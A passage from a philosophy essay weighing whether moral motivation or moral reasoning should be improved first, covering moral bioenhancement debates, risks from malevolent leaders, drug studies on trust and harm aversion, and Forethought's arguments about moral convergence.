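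| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 39% | 1% |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 9.5% |

A malevolent minority of one in a million hardly matters when a thousand people are capable of causing catastrophic harm, but it is decisive when ten million are, however decent everyone else is. The table also shows that halving the malevolent share helps a good deal while few people have this power, but almost not at all once ten million do, so moral enhancement would then have to achieve much more. Harris similarly objects that Persson and Savulescu speak of eliminating the risk, although on their own account the enhancement would only reduce malevolence.

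A modest improvement could do more than this suggests if it reached everybody. Suppose malice followed a bell curve, with one person in a million beyond the dangerous threshold. Lowering everyone's malice by half a standard deviation would leave only about one in thirteen million beyond it. The chance that a million capable people include at least one such person would fall from 63% to about 7%. But this assumes that the worst people respond to the treatment as well as everyone else does, and there is little reason to expect that of people who feel no sympathy.

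Restricting access to dangerous materials would also reduce the risk, and it doesn't require anyone to have a better character. When *p* is small, the risk depends almost entirely on *N* multiplied by *p*, so keeping the materials away from 99% of the people who could otherwise get them reduces the risk just as much as making 99% of malevolent people harmless. Persson and Savulescu's premises show that the product must be reduced, but not that *p* is the factor to reduce.

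Harris also objects that wickedness may not be the main danger. He quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that "in a global village there will be global village idiots". A careless laboratory worker can release a virus without wishing anybody ill, and cognitive enhancement might make such people rarer. Persson and Savulescu accept that incompetence may be as dangerous as malice. They say they claimed only that moral enhancement is necessary for removing the danger, not that it is sufficient. Their reply is consistent, but it gives up any claim that moral enhancement should come first, since most of the risk would come from careless people if they outnumbered malevolent ones by ten to one.

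### The partial majority

Much of Persson and Savulescu's case concerns harm done by people who do not want it for its own sake. In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) respond to William MacAskill, who is optimistic about the long-term future because people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do evil for its own sake. They agree about these motives but reply that people do most harm as a means to something else, as a side effect or by mistake. They add that because harm is so easy to do, ordinary people looking after themselves and their families will do a lot of it. A government could start a nuclear war to gain territory, with no wish to see anyone suffer.

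They trace this partiality to evolution. For most of human history people lived in groups of no more than about 150, with tools that affected only their surroundings. Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Unfit for the future*, an essay drawn from the book, list several habits of mind that suited such a life:

- People care most about the near future and about a small circle of family and friends, and they tend to mistrust strangers.
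- They mind a loss more than they value a gain of the same size.
- They feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent.
- They feel less responsible when they cause harm together with many others.

Climate change is the essay's main example, because all these habits make it worse. The damage falls mostly on strangers and on later generations, and each person's share of it is too small to notice. (It is also a problem of collective action, since one person's restraint achieves little if others carry on.)

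Some people hope that democracy could correct for these habits, because of a theorem about juries. If 10,001 voters each have a 51% chance of choosing the better of two policies, independently of one another, the majority will choose it about 98% of the time. But Savulescu and Persson point out that the theorem also works in reverse. If partiality towards the present lowers each voter's chance to 49%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. Real voters are not independent, so neither figure is realistic, but voting still does not cancel out a bias that most voters share.

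A defender of the reasoning-first view could accept nearly all of this and draw a different conclusion. Several items on the list are beliefs as much as motives. Moral philosophers commonly debate whether failing to prevent a harm is as bad as causing it, and whether responsibility shrinks when people share it. Savulescu and Persson write that if we reject the usual beliefs, we will see that rich countries bear more responsibility for misery in poor ones than we tend to think. That sounds like a call for better moral reasoning. They would have to answer that people who reject those beliefs still won't give up their comforts for strangers. That may well be true, but the evolutionary story does not establish it.

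### Malevolent leaders

One can worry about bad motives without expecting moral drugs to help. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) focus on the few people who gain great power. They use *malevolence* to mean very high levels of some of the traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. People who score high on one tend to score high on the others. The essay's main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and Hitler had people film the slow executions of men who had plotted to kill him.

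In the formula above, *N* is small for heads of government, but *p* may be much larger than in the general population because people obsessed with power work hard to get it. Nine states have nuclear weapons. If one leader in a hundred were malevolent, there would be about a 9% chance that at least one of these nine states had a malevolent leader. If the struggle for power raised the share to one in twenty, the chance would be 37%.

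Althaus and Baumann worry most about malevolent people who control very advanced technology. A dictator who had obedient AI systems and could escape death by copying his mind into a computer might rule permanently. A merely reckless leader might cause human extinction, but a sadistic one whom nobody could restrain could cause something worse.

Althaus and Baumann call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broad dangers, such as great-power war and political extremism, "fairly weak". Historians may find signs of malevolence more readily in leaders who did great harm, and overlook them in leaders who did good. Ideology and political instability may explain these dangers better than personality does. Himmler is also an awkward case, because if Bennett was right that Himmler felt ordinary sympathy and overrode it from a sense of duty, a test for sadism might not have flagged him.

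Still, this part of the motivation-first view is largely unaffected by the objection that nobody has settled how partial people ought to be, since under nearly every moral outlook sadists should not command armies. The proposal also does not require changing anyone's character, only keeping certain people out of certain jobs.

Screening for malevolent people is difficult because most existing tests are questionnaires or interviews, and a clever malevolent person can lie. Researchers have studied psychopathy mostly in prisons, among people who got caught. A widely used checklist counts impulsiveness as a sign of psychopathy, along with cruelty and lack of guilt, but Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people are cruel and have excellent self-control. They suggest asking a person's former colleagues and friends about them, and in the longer run using brain scans to detect pleasure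 at the sight of pain. They compare this screening to the background checks that people already accept for a top-secret security clearance.

Even a good test would make many mistakes. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidates for office are malevolent, and that a test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would correctly flag 9 malevolent candidates and wrongly flag about 50 others. A government could also use the test to brand its opponents as psychopaths. For a very powerful post, it may be worth turning away some decent people if someone independent runs the test.

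Many of the political remedies are old, such as elections, the separation of powers and stable institutions. Althaus and Baumann admit that people have probably already found and adopted many of the best. *Risks from malevolent actors*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, rates work on the problem as "sometimes recommended". It says this work could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but that 80,000 Hours knows of fewer good opportunities here than in its top priority areas.

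Althaus and Baumann also consider genetic differences, which they estimate account for 30 to 50% of the variation in adult personality. They do not advocate genetic enhancement as such, but think that if parents come to select embryos for intelligence, it will be important to avoid producing highly intelligent psychopaths. A cautious form of selection would exclude only embryos whose genetic scores for the dark traits are above the 99th percentile. They warn that a totalitarian state could use the same methods to breed out rebelliousness by labelling it "antisocial tendencies".

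### Is reasoning enough?

Harris thinks that most real moral enhancement is cognitive. The philosopher Tom Douglas had suggested weakening "counter-moral emotions", such as a strong aversion to certain racial groups. Harris thinks such an aversion usually comes with beliefs about those groups, which education can correct if they are false, and he doubts that it is a brute reaction like a fear of spiders. He credits education, public disapproval and legislation with a dramatic reduction in racism over the last century. He also fears that a drug that dulled aversions would dull good ones too, such as the horror people feel at someone who has tortured their friend.

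Persson and Savulescu agree that learning the truth helps against racism but do not think it removes all hostility to outsiders. They suspect that anti-racism is often a façade, and cite the violence in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. They also say that moral progress since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates has been small compared with technological progress, despite all the teaching. But they quote Steven Pinker's estimate that two billion people would have died in the wars of the twentieth century, instead of 100 million, if people had killed each other at the rate of a typical tribal society. That twentyfold reduction happened without moral drugs, which complicates their claim that teaching has achieved little.

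The two sides disagree most directly about weakness of will. Harris admits that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should. Yet in a later book, *How to be Good*, he calls efforts to increase sympathy "ethically otiose", and says that someone who fails to help the global poor needs only to know what is right, plus something like a stiffening of the sinews. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) ask what stiffened sinews could be except stronger motivation. They seem to be right, because anyone who thinks people can knowingly do wrong has to accept that something besides knowledge determines whether they do right.

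They are also careful to say that sympathy without judgement isn't enough, because people feel most for the suffering in front of them. What they want is more sympathy in response to reasons for it. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, takes up the difference between an enhancement that ensures an improvement in morality and one that simply makes people more motivated to be moral. The second could do harm in people whose moral beliefs are badly wrong. (Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014), doubt that cognitive and moral enhancement are separable aims in the first place.)

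### Science first?

Fenton argues that Persson and Savulescu cannot consistently want to speed up moral bioenhancement and slow down science, because moral bioenhancement depends on further science. She also disputes their comparison of accelerating science to entering a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, which they thought would be almost crazy. Fenton replies that the gain is small only for people who already live well. Someone whose crops have failed, or who has an incurable disease, stands to gain much more. She adds that not accelerating science is also risky, since humanity may need cleverer scientists to survive climate change.

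Harris adds that waiting does harm, because people die every day of diseases that faster research might have cured, and nobody knows when or whether moral bioenhancement will arrive.

Persson and Savulescu answer that they never proposed to wait. In 2008 they wrote that scientific progress was for the worse "in one respect", and left open whether it was worse overall. They later speculated that technological development has been bad on balance ever since it gave people the means to cause Ultimate Harm, and will remain so until people can handle those means responsibly. They still wanted science to continue, with some of it redirected towards moral bioenhancement. They also give special weight to even very slight risks of the greatest catastrophes, so ordinary benefits, however large, may not compensate for them. By 2024 they were saying that humanity urgently needs moral enhancement "and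 perhaps also cognitive enhancement", so that people can better predict the effects of their actions.

This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it leaves a much weaker claim about priority. If both kinds of enhancement should go ahead together, "motivation first" can only mean that motivation should get a larger share of new funding and researchers than it gets now. That is easy to accept, since very little money goes to it. Dai makes the same claim about metaphilosophy.

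### Freedom to do wrong

In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris takes this as a warning, because he thinks doing good has no merit unless one could have done otherwise, and that an effective moral drug would take that choice away. He says he would not wish to trade freedom for survival, though he admits he might lack the courage to choose freedom.

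Persson and Savulescu offer him a dilemma. If people can be free even when causes fully determine what they do, then a drug that makes them more likely to do what they think is right doesn't make them less free. It makes them like people who are naturally kind, whom nobody calls unfree. If freedom requires that our choices are not fully determined, then no drug can fully determine them, and we remain free. The second half of this argument is incomplete, because a drug could reduce the number of undetermined choices without eliminating them, which on that theory would make a person less free. But the first half is persuasive. Loving parents find it psychologically impossible to torture their child, and this does not seem to be a loss of liberty that anyone should regret.

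Persson and Savulescu imagine a *God Machine*, a computer that reads everyone's thoughts and changes the mind of anyone about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape. They concede that it would take away a freedom, and that it isn't moral enhancement, since it would not improve anyone's motives. They still think that what it spared the victims would justify it. Harris calls the machine horrific, likens life under it to slavery, and asks who would regulate it. Persson and Savulescu suggest an elected assembly, with some rules that the assembly could never change. Fallible people would have to write these permanent rules about what others may decide, which is a form of lock-in.

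In 2008, Persson and Savulescu also argued that moral enhancement should be compulsory if it ever became safe and effective. The philosopher Vojin Rakić shares their interest in moral bioenhancement but argues that it should be voluntary, because compulsion sacrifices freedom for the sake of survival. He says people can freely choose to be enhanced, so that the enhancement expresses their free will instead of overriding it. Persson and Savulescu reply that a treatment works only to the extent that biological causes determine the will, so choosing it freely, in the indeterminist sense, could not make it fully effective.

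The more practical problem with a voluntary scheme is that someone who wants to release a plague will not volunteer. If every decent person took the treatment and the one in a million refused, the figures in the table would not change. A voluntary scheme looks much better against ordinary partiality, because it could sway an election without reaching everyone. So the argument for compulsion depends on the need to treat the malevolent few, who are the hardest people to find and perhaps the hardest to treat.

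Compulsion would also require a government willing to impose it. Andersson (2014), in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*, argues that the moral failings that make enhancement seem necessary would prevent it from working. Voters who won't accept a carbon tax for the sake of their grandchildren may not accept a compulsory drug either. Savulescu and Persson call this the bootstrapping problem and do not claim to solve it. They say only that the situation is desperate enough to justify looking into the technology.

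### Do the means exist?

Persson and Savulescu's reasons for expecting biomedical methods to work are fairly general. They say that altruism and the sense of justice have evolutionary origins, and that identical twins resemble each other in both. They also believe that women are on average more altruistic than men, and suggest making men more like women in this respect. They take this difference as good evidence of a biological basis, but men and women are also brought up differently. And even if a trait has a biological basis, there may be no drug that safely improves it.

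Much of the early hope rested on oxytocin, a hormone involved in maternal care and pair bonding, and *What Do We Have to Lose?* names it as a source of Persson and Savulescu's optimism. In *Oxytocin increases trust in humans*, Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues (2005) gave male volunteers a nasal spray containing either oxytocin or a placebo. Those playing investors each had 12 units of money and could send some or all of it to a stranger. The experimenters tripled whatever was sent, and the stranger decided how much to give back. Of the 29 investors who had taken oxytocin, 13 sent everything, compared with 6 of the 29 who had taken the placebo. Oxytocin made no difference when chance decided the return, so it had not simply made the men more willing to gamble. But it did not make the strangers give back more, so even taken at face value, the experiment showed an increase in trust but not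 in trustworthiness.

The result did not replicate. In *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust*, Declerck, Boone and colleagues (2020) fixed their methods in advance and tested 677 people, which gave them a better than 95% chance of detecting the original effect if it was real. Ernst Fehr, one of the original researchers, worked on the replication. They found no effect on trust in the condition that reproduced the 2005 experiment. An exploratory analysis of a second condition, in which the players had no contact beforehand, found tentative evidence that oxytocin might increase trust in people who are not inclined to trust others, but this would need to be tested in a separate study.

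Other experiments suggested that oxytocin might even do harm. In *Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism*, De Dreu, Greer and colleagues (2011) gave Dutch men oxytocin or a placebo and asked them, among other things, whether they would sacrifice one man to save several others. Those on oxytocin were less willing to sacrifice a man with a Dutch name than one with an Arab or German name, while those on the placebo made no distinction. Such a drug would strengthen the partiality that worries Persson and Savulescu. These experiments were also small, and after what happened to the trust study they deserve the same caution.

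The evidence on serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, is harder to interpret. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior*, Crockett, Clark and colleagues (2010) gave at most a few dozen healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin levels, and on other occasions a placebo or a different drug. On citalopram, the volunteers were less likely to approve of killing one person to save several, in cases such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. They were also less likely to reject an unfair offer of money, where rejecting it would have cost the other player his share.

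A utilitarian who thinks one should push the man will say that the drug made people's moral judgement worse, while someone who thinks that pushing him is murder will say that it made it better. Accepting unfair offers may be kind to the person who makes them, but it does not enforce fairness, which is one of the two things Persson and Savulescu want people to care about more. *Normal Human Variation* notes that Harris has repeatedly used the citalopram study in his objections to moral drugs. The disagreement about the footbridge gives some support to the reasoning-first view, since no laboratory result can tell us which judgement is correct.

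In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm in Moral Decision Making* (2015), Crockett, Siegel and colleagues offered 175 healthy adults real money in return for electric shocks, either to themselves or to a stranger, instead of posing imaginary dilemmas. On a placebo, people gave up about 35 pence per shock to spare themselves and 44 pence to spare the stranger. On citalopram, they gave up about 60 and 73 pence. The amount they gave up for the stranger was about 26% higher than for themselves on the placebo and about 22% higher on citalopram. The drug therefore increased a general dislike of causing pain, with no sign of a shift in concern from self to others.

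Reviews list further effects. *What Do We Have to Lose?* mentions a study in which antidepressants of this type led people to divide money more equally. *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters* (2021) reports that propranolol, a heart drug, can reduce implicit racial bias, and *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* (2022) notes that some researchers have used brain stimulation to reduce impulsiveness in psychopaths. Robert Sparrow observes in *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* that enthusiasts extrapolate from a few studies. The oxytocin and citalopram experiments measured choices that healthy volunteers made within hours of a dose, while playing for small sums. A drug could pass every such test and still not affect how someone votes ten years later or whether he builds a weapon.

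Persson and Savulescu have never claimed that the methods are ready. In 2011 they wrote that finding and applying them would take "quite possibly too much time", and in 2012 that they might work no better than education or social reform. The one established treatment they point to is hormonal castration, which lowers the sex drive of paedophiles and so the risk that they will abuse children. It suppresses a dangerous desire without necessarily making the patient care more about children. Althaus and Baumann report that malevolence has no established treatment, and cite a review of attempts to treat psychopathy that reached pessimistic conclusions about all of them.

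## The case that reasoning and motivation are needed together

Persson and Savulescu's warning about cognitive enhancement assumes that people can become cleverer without becoming better. Some philosophers deny this, because they think wisdom is part of both a good mind and a good character. Others accept it, but argue that neither cleverness nor goodness achieves much alone. It makes little sense to ask which to improve first if the two are inseparable, but if they are separable and need each other, we can still ask which is scarcer or easier to increase.

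### Can they come apart?

Carter and Gordon defend the inseparability claim in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*. They think enhancing a mind means making it better as a mind, and that Persson and Savulescu wrongly equate this with giving it more knowledge. They imagine two people who know a great deal but are not fully wise. Derek spends so much time memorising sports statistics that his friendships suffer and he cannot make sensible everyday decisions. Matilda knows how to live well only because a newspaper columnist gave her a long list of advice, which she accepts without asking why any of it might be true.

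Carter and Gordon argue that wisdom is also a moral good. Nobody can live well without knowing how to, and most writers on wisdom think a wicked person cannot be wise. So if improving a person's thinking includes making them wiser, it also includes improving them morally.

Improving motivation may also require improving reasoning. Persson and Savulescu want people to be properly grateful, angry and forgiving, and many philosophers think that such emotions contain judgements. Martha Nussbaum goes further, holding that being angry with someone simply is judging that they have wronged you. If emotions do contain judgements, making people's emotions morally better partly means making their judgements better.

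Carter and Gordon do not claim that better thinking is enough to make someone good, and they reject Plato's view that people who know what is right will do it. But their argument depends heavily on how they define cognitive enhancement. Persson and Savulescu fear a would-be poisoner who takes a pill that improves his memory and his grasp of chemistry. If real cognitive enhancement has to include wisdom, the pill is not a complete enhancement, but the poisoner is just as dangerous. The point about emotions has the same weakness. A psychopath can judge correctly that his victim is in pain and not care. Nussbaum could answer that compassion also includes the judgement that the victim's life is important to one's own flourishing, which the psychopath does not make. But a better memory or a course in logic would not lead him to make it.

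Their practical advice does not depend on the definition. They would stop sorting enhancements into moral and cognitive ones and instead ask which trait each proposal improves, what else it changes, whether people would treat each other better, and whether it would make destructive technology more likely. One could also start from a particular threat and ask which traits cause it and which would help prevent it. Better attention might do the most to prevent laboratory accidents, for example, and less cruelty might do the most to prevent torture. Either way, one looks for the binding constraint on each problem separately, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same every time.

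### Enhancing the researchers first

Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2022), accept that a few people with enhanced intelligence could do catastrophic harm. They also share Fenton's view that moral enhancement depends on further science, and cleverer scientists would make the advances sooner. If society holds back cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement is ready, it therefore delays both, a predicament they call a "spinning wheel of delays". (Persson and Savulescu deny that they ever proposed to wait, so the charge applies only to a stricter policy than theirs.)

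Gordon and Ragonese propose two stages. At first, only researchers working on moral enhancement would receive new cognitive enhancements, under regulation and after psychological screening. Once these researchers had produced a safe and effective moral enhancement, anyone could take it, but only those who did could also receive cognitive enhancement.

The risk in the first stage seems small. If very few people want to cause a catastrophe, a small group of researchers is unlikely to include such a person, even without screening. The chance could be higher, though, because anyone who wanted the drugs for a terrible purpose would have a reason to join the project. Gordon and Ragonese accept that the drugs might also leak to the public, but think this is less dangerous than having no moral enhancement.

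The second stage improves on a purely voluntary scheme because it would give ambitious people with no interest in becoming kinder a reason to take the moral treatment. A malevolent person who refused both treatments would gain no new abilities, but would keep those he already had. But the stage can't begin until an effective moral enhancement exists, which could take a very long time given the failure to replicate the oxytocin result. Harris's complaint about people dying while they wait would then apply to everyone outside the laboratory. Somebody would also have to certify that the treatment worked, and as with citalopram, that could depend on disputed moral questions. So the scheme needs some moral philosophy before its second stage can begin.

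*Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity* (2017) recommends a different combination, improving cognition while weakening self-interest so that people's existing moral feelings can play a larger part. It argues that strengthening moral motives directly is likely to have serious unintended effects. The combination could work well for the shopper who cares about hens but cares more about saving two dollars. But weakening self-interest would do nothing to correct a fanatic, whose moral feelings are the problem and who may already care little for his own comfort. It could even make him more dangerous, since fear of prison or death would no longer restrain him.

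### Training better judges

Savulescu has also defended a kind of moral enhancement that aims at judgement. Schaefer and Savulescu (2016), in *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, ask how to make judges, officials and voters more likely to reach correct moral conclusions. We cannot simply pick the people who give the right answers, because that would require knowing the answers already. So they look for habits of thought that should help whatever the answers are. They adapt a 1951 paper in which John Rawls described "competent judges", and arrive at six features:

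- *Logical competence* is the ability to draw valid conclusions and notice contradictions.
- *Conceptual understanding* is a clear grasp of ideas such as killing or justice.
- *Empirical competence* includes a good memory, wide factual knowledge and skill in weighing evidence.
- *Openness to revision* is willingness to change one's mind for good reasons.
- *Empathetic understanding* is the ability to appreciate what somebody else is going through.
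- *Bias avoidance* means keeping irrelevant considerations, such as one's own advantage, out of a moral judgement.

Suppose a voter believes that all corrupt politicians should be punished, that her favourite politician is mildly corrupt, and that her favourite should not be punished. Logical competence lets her see that these beliefs conflict, and openness makes her willing to give one up.

Schaefer and Savulescu's six features include empathy, openness and resistance to selfish bias, but not the motivation to act on one's moral beliefs, so they are not a compromise between the reasoning-first and motivation-first views. Someone could have all six, conclude that keeping hens in cages is wrong, and still buy the caged eggs. Schaefer and Savulescu choose empathy over sympathy because sympathy includes a wish to relieve suffering, and they do not want to assume in advance that suffering should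 be relieved. Even a skilled torturer could have excellent empathetic understanding. They call openness a motivational feature, but they distinguish this motive to revise one's beliefs from the motive to act on them.

So procedural enhancement is the reasoning-first view plus one small motive. Schaefer and Savulescu more or less agree, since they accept that their programme could be described as making people "better philosophers". Dai doubts that anyone yet knows what makes philosophical reasoning succeed, but they think philosophical methods are at least somewhat more reliable than not reflecting at all. Their view is consistent with Savulescu's work with Persson, because he and Schaefer present better deliberation as an addition to better motives.

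Schaefer and Savulescu consider an objection they call "garbage in, garbage out". A more consistent Huckleberry Finn might have noticed that his sympathy for Jim conflicted with his principles, dismissed the sympathy as a bias, and turned Jim in. They reply that even if people are as likely to resolve a contradiction the wrong way as the right way, resolving it at least leaves them with fewer sets of beliefs that cannot all be true.

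Becoming more consistent does not by itself make someone's beliefs more accurate. If someone believes both a claim and its opposite, one of the two beliefs is true. If they drop one at random, the belief they keep has a 50% chance of being true, so on average they are no more accurate than before. Consistency improves accuracy only if people do better than chance at deciding what to give up. The programme's other features could help with that. If Huck had known more about the people his society enslaved, and had fully imagined what Jim would suffer, he would have had good reasons to give up the principle and keep the sympathy. The programme therefore seems most promising when all its parts are combined, and a course in logic alone could easily make a person with bad principles worse.

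Staying neutral about values also makes it harder to say what counts as a bias. Some people think putting compatriots first is a bias, while others think it is a duty. As a fallback, Schaefer and Savulescu define a bias as a factor that is irrelevant by the person's own standards. By that definition, a racist who sincerely thinks race is morally relevant is not biased. Schaefer and Savulescu reply that most racists today fall short of standards they accept, so the definition would still cover a good deal of bias. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* borrows some of the same criteria for a proposed AI called SocrAI, which would question users about their moral views without favouring any values of its own.

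### What moral agreement would have to include

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, asks whether humanity is likely to reach a "mostly-great" future, meaning one that captures most of the value it could have achieved. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that few possible futures meet this standard, so people probably won't reach one by accident. One way to get there would be widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence (WAM-convergence), in which most people with power come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and care significantly about promoting the good de dicto, meaning whatever turns out to be good.

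Moorhouse and MacAskill's standard requires both capacity and motive because a world that lacked either would not become mostly great by trying to. Sincere fanatics who all shared one false creed would agree widely and be motivated to act, but their moral views would be wrong. In a world of egoists who had all read the correct book of ethics, people would have accurate views but no motivation to act on them.

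Many people expect something like WAM-convergence. In their forum post *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) report that a surprising number of people think even a world ruled by one person would have a good chance of ending up nearly as good as possible, because the ruler would work out what was best and then want to do it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is unlikely, even if nothing like human extinction or an early lock-in happens first.

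People expect moral views to converge partly because they already agree about so much. Almost everyone thinks health, wealth and freedom are good, and many moral disagreements are really about facts. Forethought replies that people value these things partly because they are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both build hospitals. But with powerful enough technology, the first might want to create beings in undifferentiated bliss who have hardly any preferences, and the second might find such a future nearly worthless.

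Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. In 1890, after intense pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced that God had told him to end the Church's practice of polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If such pressure produced much of today's agreement, it may not last once the pressure ends.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have done very little moral reflection so far. By analogy, two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres must still be close together, but this is little evidence that they will be close after a hundred miles. In a footnote, Forethought models reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time. If two people each took 10,000 one-metre steps in random directions, they would typically end up about 140 metres apart.

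But this model assumes that nothing draws the walkers to the same place. Suppose each step also took both of them 1% of the way towards a common point. The distance between them would then level off at about ten metres. So the model illustrates divergence but isn't evidence that it happens. Whether people's moral views diverge depends on whether good arguments pull them together, which depends partly on whether there is a moral truth to find.

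### Good advice that nobody takes

Suppose everyone had an AI adviser that was wiser than any philosopher. The advisers could correct factual mistakes and point out bad inferences, and each person could run simulations of themselves reflecting for millions of years. This would give people vast moral capacity. Forethought gives three reasons why they might still not converge on a good view and act on it.

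The advisers might tell different people different things. A person who starts with different intuitions, or who wants to reflect in a different way, could reach a different conclusion without making a mistake.

People might also not want open-ended moral advice. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is wrong. Others might reject the results of reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone buying a birthday present for their partner. This person might suspect that after countless years of ethical thought they would no longer see why their partner should come before a stranger, and still buy the present. Some arguments would also be hard for an adviser to explain because they are too far from what the listener knows, just as it would be hard to convince a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE that online privacy matters.

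Finally, people might remain selfish. An egoist with a brilliant adviser would ask it how to get more of what he wants.

The last two reasons are the best evidence in the essay that capacity and motivation are both needed, because they apply however good the reasoning is. They do not show that people need to become saints. Patients take medicine they do not understand because they want to be well and trust the doctor. Someone with a fairly weak wish to do good could follow a trusted moral adviser in the same way, at least when doing so required little sacrifice. But the wish would have to be de dicto, a wish to do whatever is in fact good, or the advice could not redirect it.

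### Alien truths and free parameters

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument against WAM-convergence is a dilemma about moral realism. If realism is true, they expect people's moral beliefs to converge more than they would otherwise. But the truth might seem weird or alien to most people, and so fail to motivate them. If externalists are right about moral judgement, people could learn the truth and carry on as before, just as many people believe they should give more to charity but don't. If internalists are right, believing the truth would motivate people, but those who suspected it would require sacrifices could avoid learning it.

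This problem is more serious the more alien the truth seems, and the longer it stays that way. Many Romans would have found it bizarre that slavery is always wrong, but people who grow up with this belief today feel its force without effort. It is easier for people to refuse to hear an argument than to keep their grandchildren from hearing it. Forethought allows that, on strong forms of realism, reflection might itself create the desire to do good. So the realist half of the dilemma is fairly weak if humanity has many generations to adjust, but much stronger if a few people make the important decisions within a decade or two.

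If anti-realism is true, there is no independent moral truth for people to converge on. Moorhouse and MacAskill focus on subjectivism, the view that what is good depends on someone's own preferences. In the simplest version, "accurate" agreement would mean that everyone came to share your present preferences, which is unlikely. In a more sophisticated version, what is good depends on what you would want after some ideal process of reflection. But if one process were objectively correct for everyone, that would require the kind of objective standard that subjectivists doubt. If each person chooses their own process, it is hard to see why they would all reach the same conclusions.

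Two people who became classical utilitarians could still disagree about what to do with a galaxy. They would have to agree on which experiences are best, including ones that no human has had, and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. People who were not utilitarians would also have to agree on how to weigh happiness against knowledge or beauty. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such open choices "free parameters". Suppose two people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each one, independently. Their chance of agreeing on all of them would be about 35% if there were ten (0.9^10) and about 4% if there were thirty.

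Even a single person might end up with two different sets of values if she reflected twice under slightly different conditions. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, an essay in a series defending anti-realism, points out that the result of ideal reflection could depend on the order in which she met the arguments, who kept her company, and how her AI adviser worded things.

This makes convergence less likely, but it also makes failing to converge less bad. If Alice's reflection could have ended in any of a hundred places, she has less reason to think the future is a failure because Bob's ended in another of them. The anti-realist half of the dilemma works best against people who think their reflection has one definite result and that any other would lose most of the value. Some anti-realists believe this, but many probably don't.

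Some commentators told Moorhouse and MacAskill that they would expect, after reflection, to want other people to get what they want too. Forethought compares this to a six-year-old's confidence that he and a classmate will be best friends forever. The comparison seems a little harsh, since wanting others to get what they want does not require friendship or even similar tastes, and so could survive a great deal of change. But this wish is another motive, and reasoning alone does not guarantee it.

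Moorhouse and MacAskill would mostly act as if people's values could converge, because they think one person could do more good if that is possible. If nobody's values converge, it may seem better to gather power for yourself than to improve others' reasoning. In that case, suppose you hold a billionth of the world's power. Because you can also bargain with others, the future is on course for a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you held all the power. Increasing your power a hundredfold would raise this to about a millionth. Now suppose instead that people, and perhaps aliens and AIs, do tend to converge, and that a surviving humanity would achieve 10% of the possible value. Raising the chance of survival by one in a hundred thousand would then be worth as much (0.00001 × 10% = one millionth), and they think a lifetime's work could do better than that. This supports working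 on both reasoning and motivation, but it assumes that we can compare value across two worlds in which value itself may be very different.

### Would great wealth make people generous?

A more hopeful argument is that people may not need much moral motivation if they become rich enough. People satisfy their selfish wants fairly quickly, since a tenth house adds much less to one's life than a first. Their altruistic wants take longer to satisfy, because helping a second million people is about as good as helping the first million. So as people get richer, they can be expected to spend a growing share of their money on others. Forethought expects those who make decisions after advanced AI arrives to be millions or even billions of times richer than people today.

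Forethought writes a person's utility as *U* = *f*(*x*) + *y*, where *x* is what they spend on themselves, *y* is what they spend on others, and each extra dollar of *x* adds less than the one before. As an invented example, let *f*(*x*) be 1,000,000 × ln(*x*), with both amounts in dollars a year. The next dollar they spend on themselves adds 1,000,000/*x*, while a dollar spent on others always adds 1, so they spend everything on themselves up to $1 million a year and give away the rest. With an income of $100,000 they give nothing, with $2 million they give half, and with $1 billion they give 99.9%. Making them ten times less altruistic would raise the threshold to $10 million, but they would still give away 99% of the $1 billion.

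The argument fails if some selfish want can never be fully satisfied. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies, or want more huge artworks than a rival has. Suppose a dollar spent on galaxies always adds 1.01 to a person's utility, while a dollar spent on others always adds 1. However rich that person becomes, they will spend everything above the threshold on galaxies and nothing on others, even though the selfish want is only slightly stronger.

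Moorhouse and MacAskill also look at how much billionaires give now. Billionaires own about $16 trillion in total, which would yield $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%. They give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6% of this potential income. At that rate, someone with exactly $1 billion, and so a potential income of $50 million, would give $3 million a year, compared with $49 million in the invented example.

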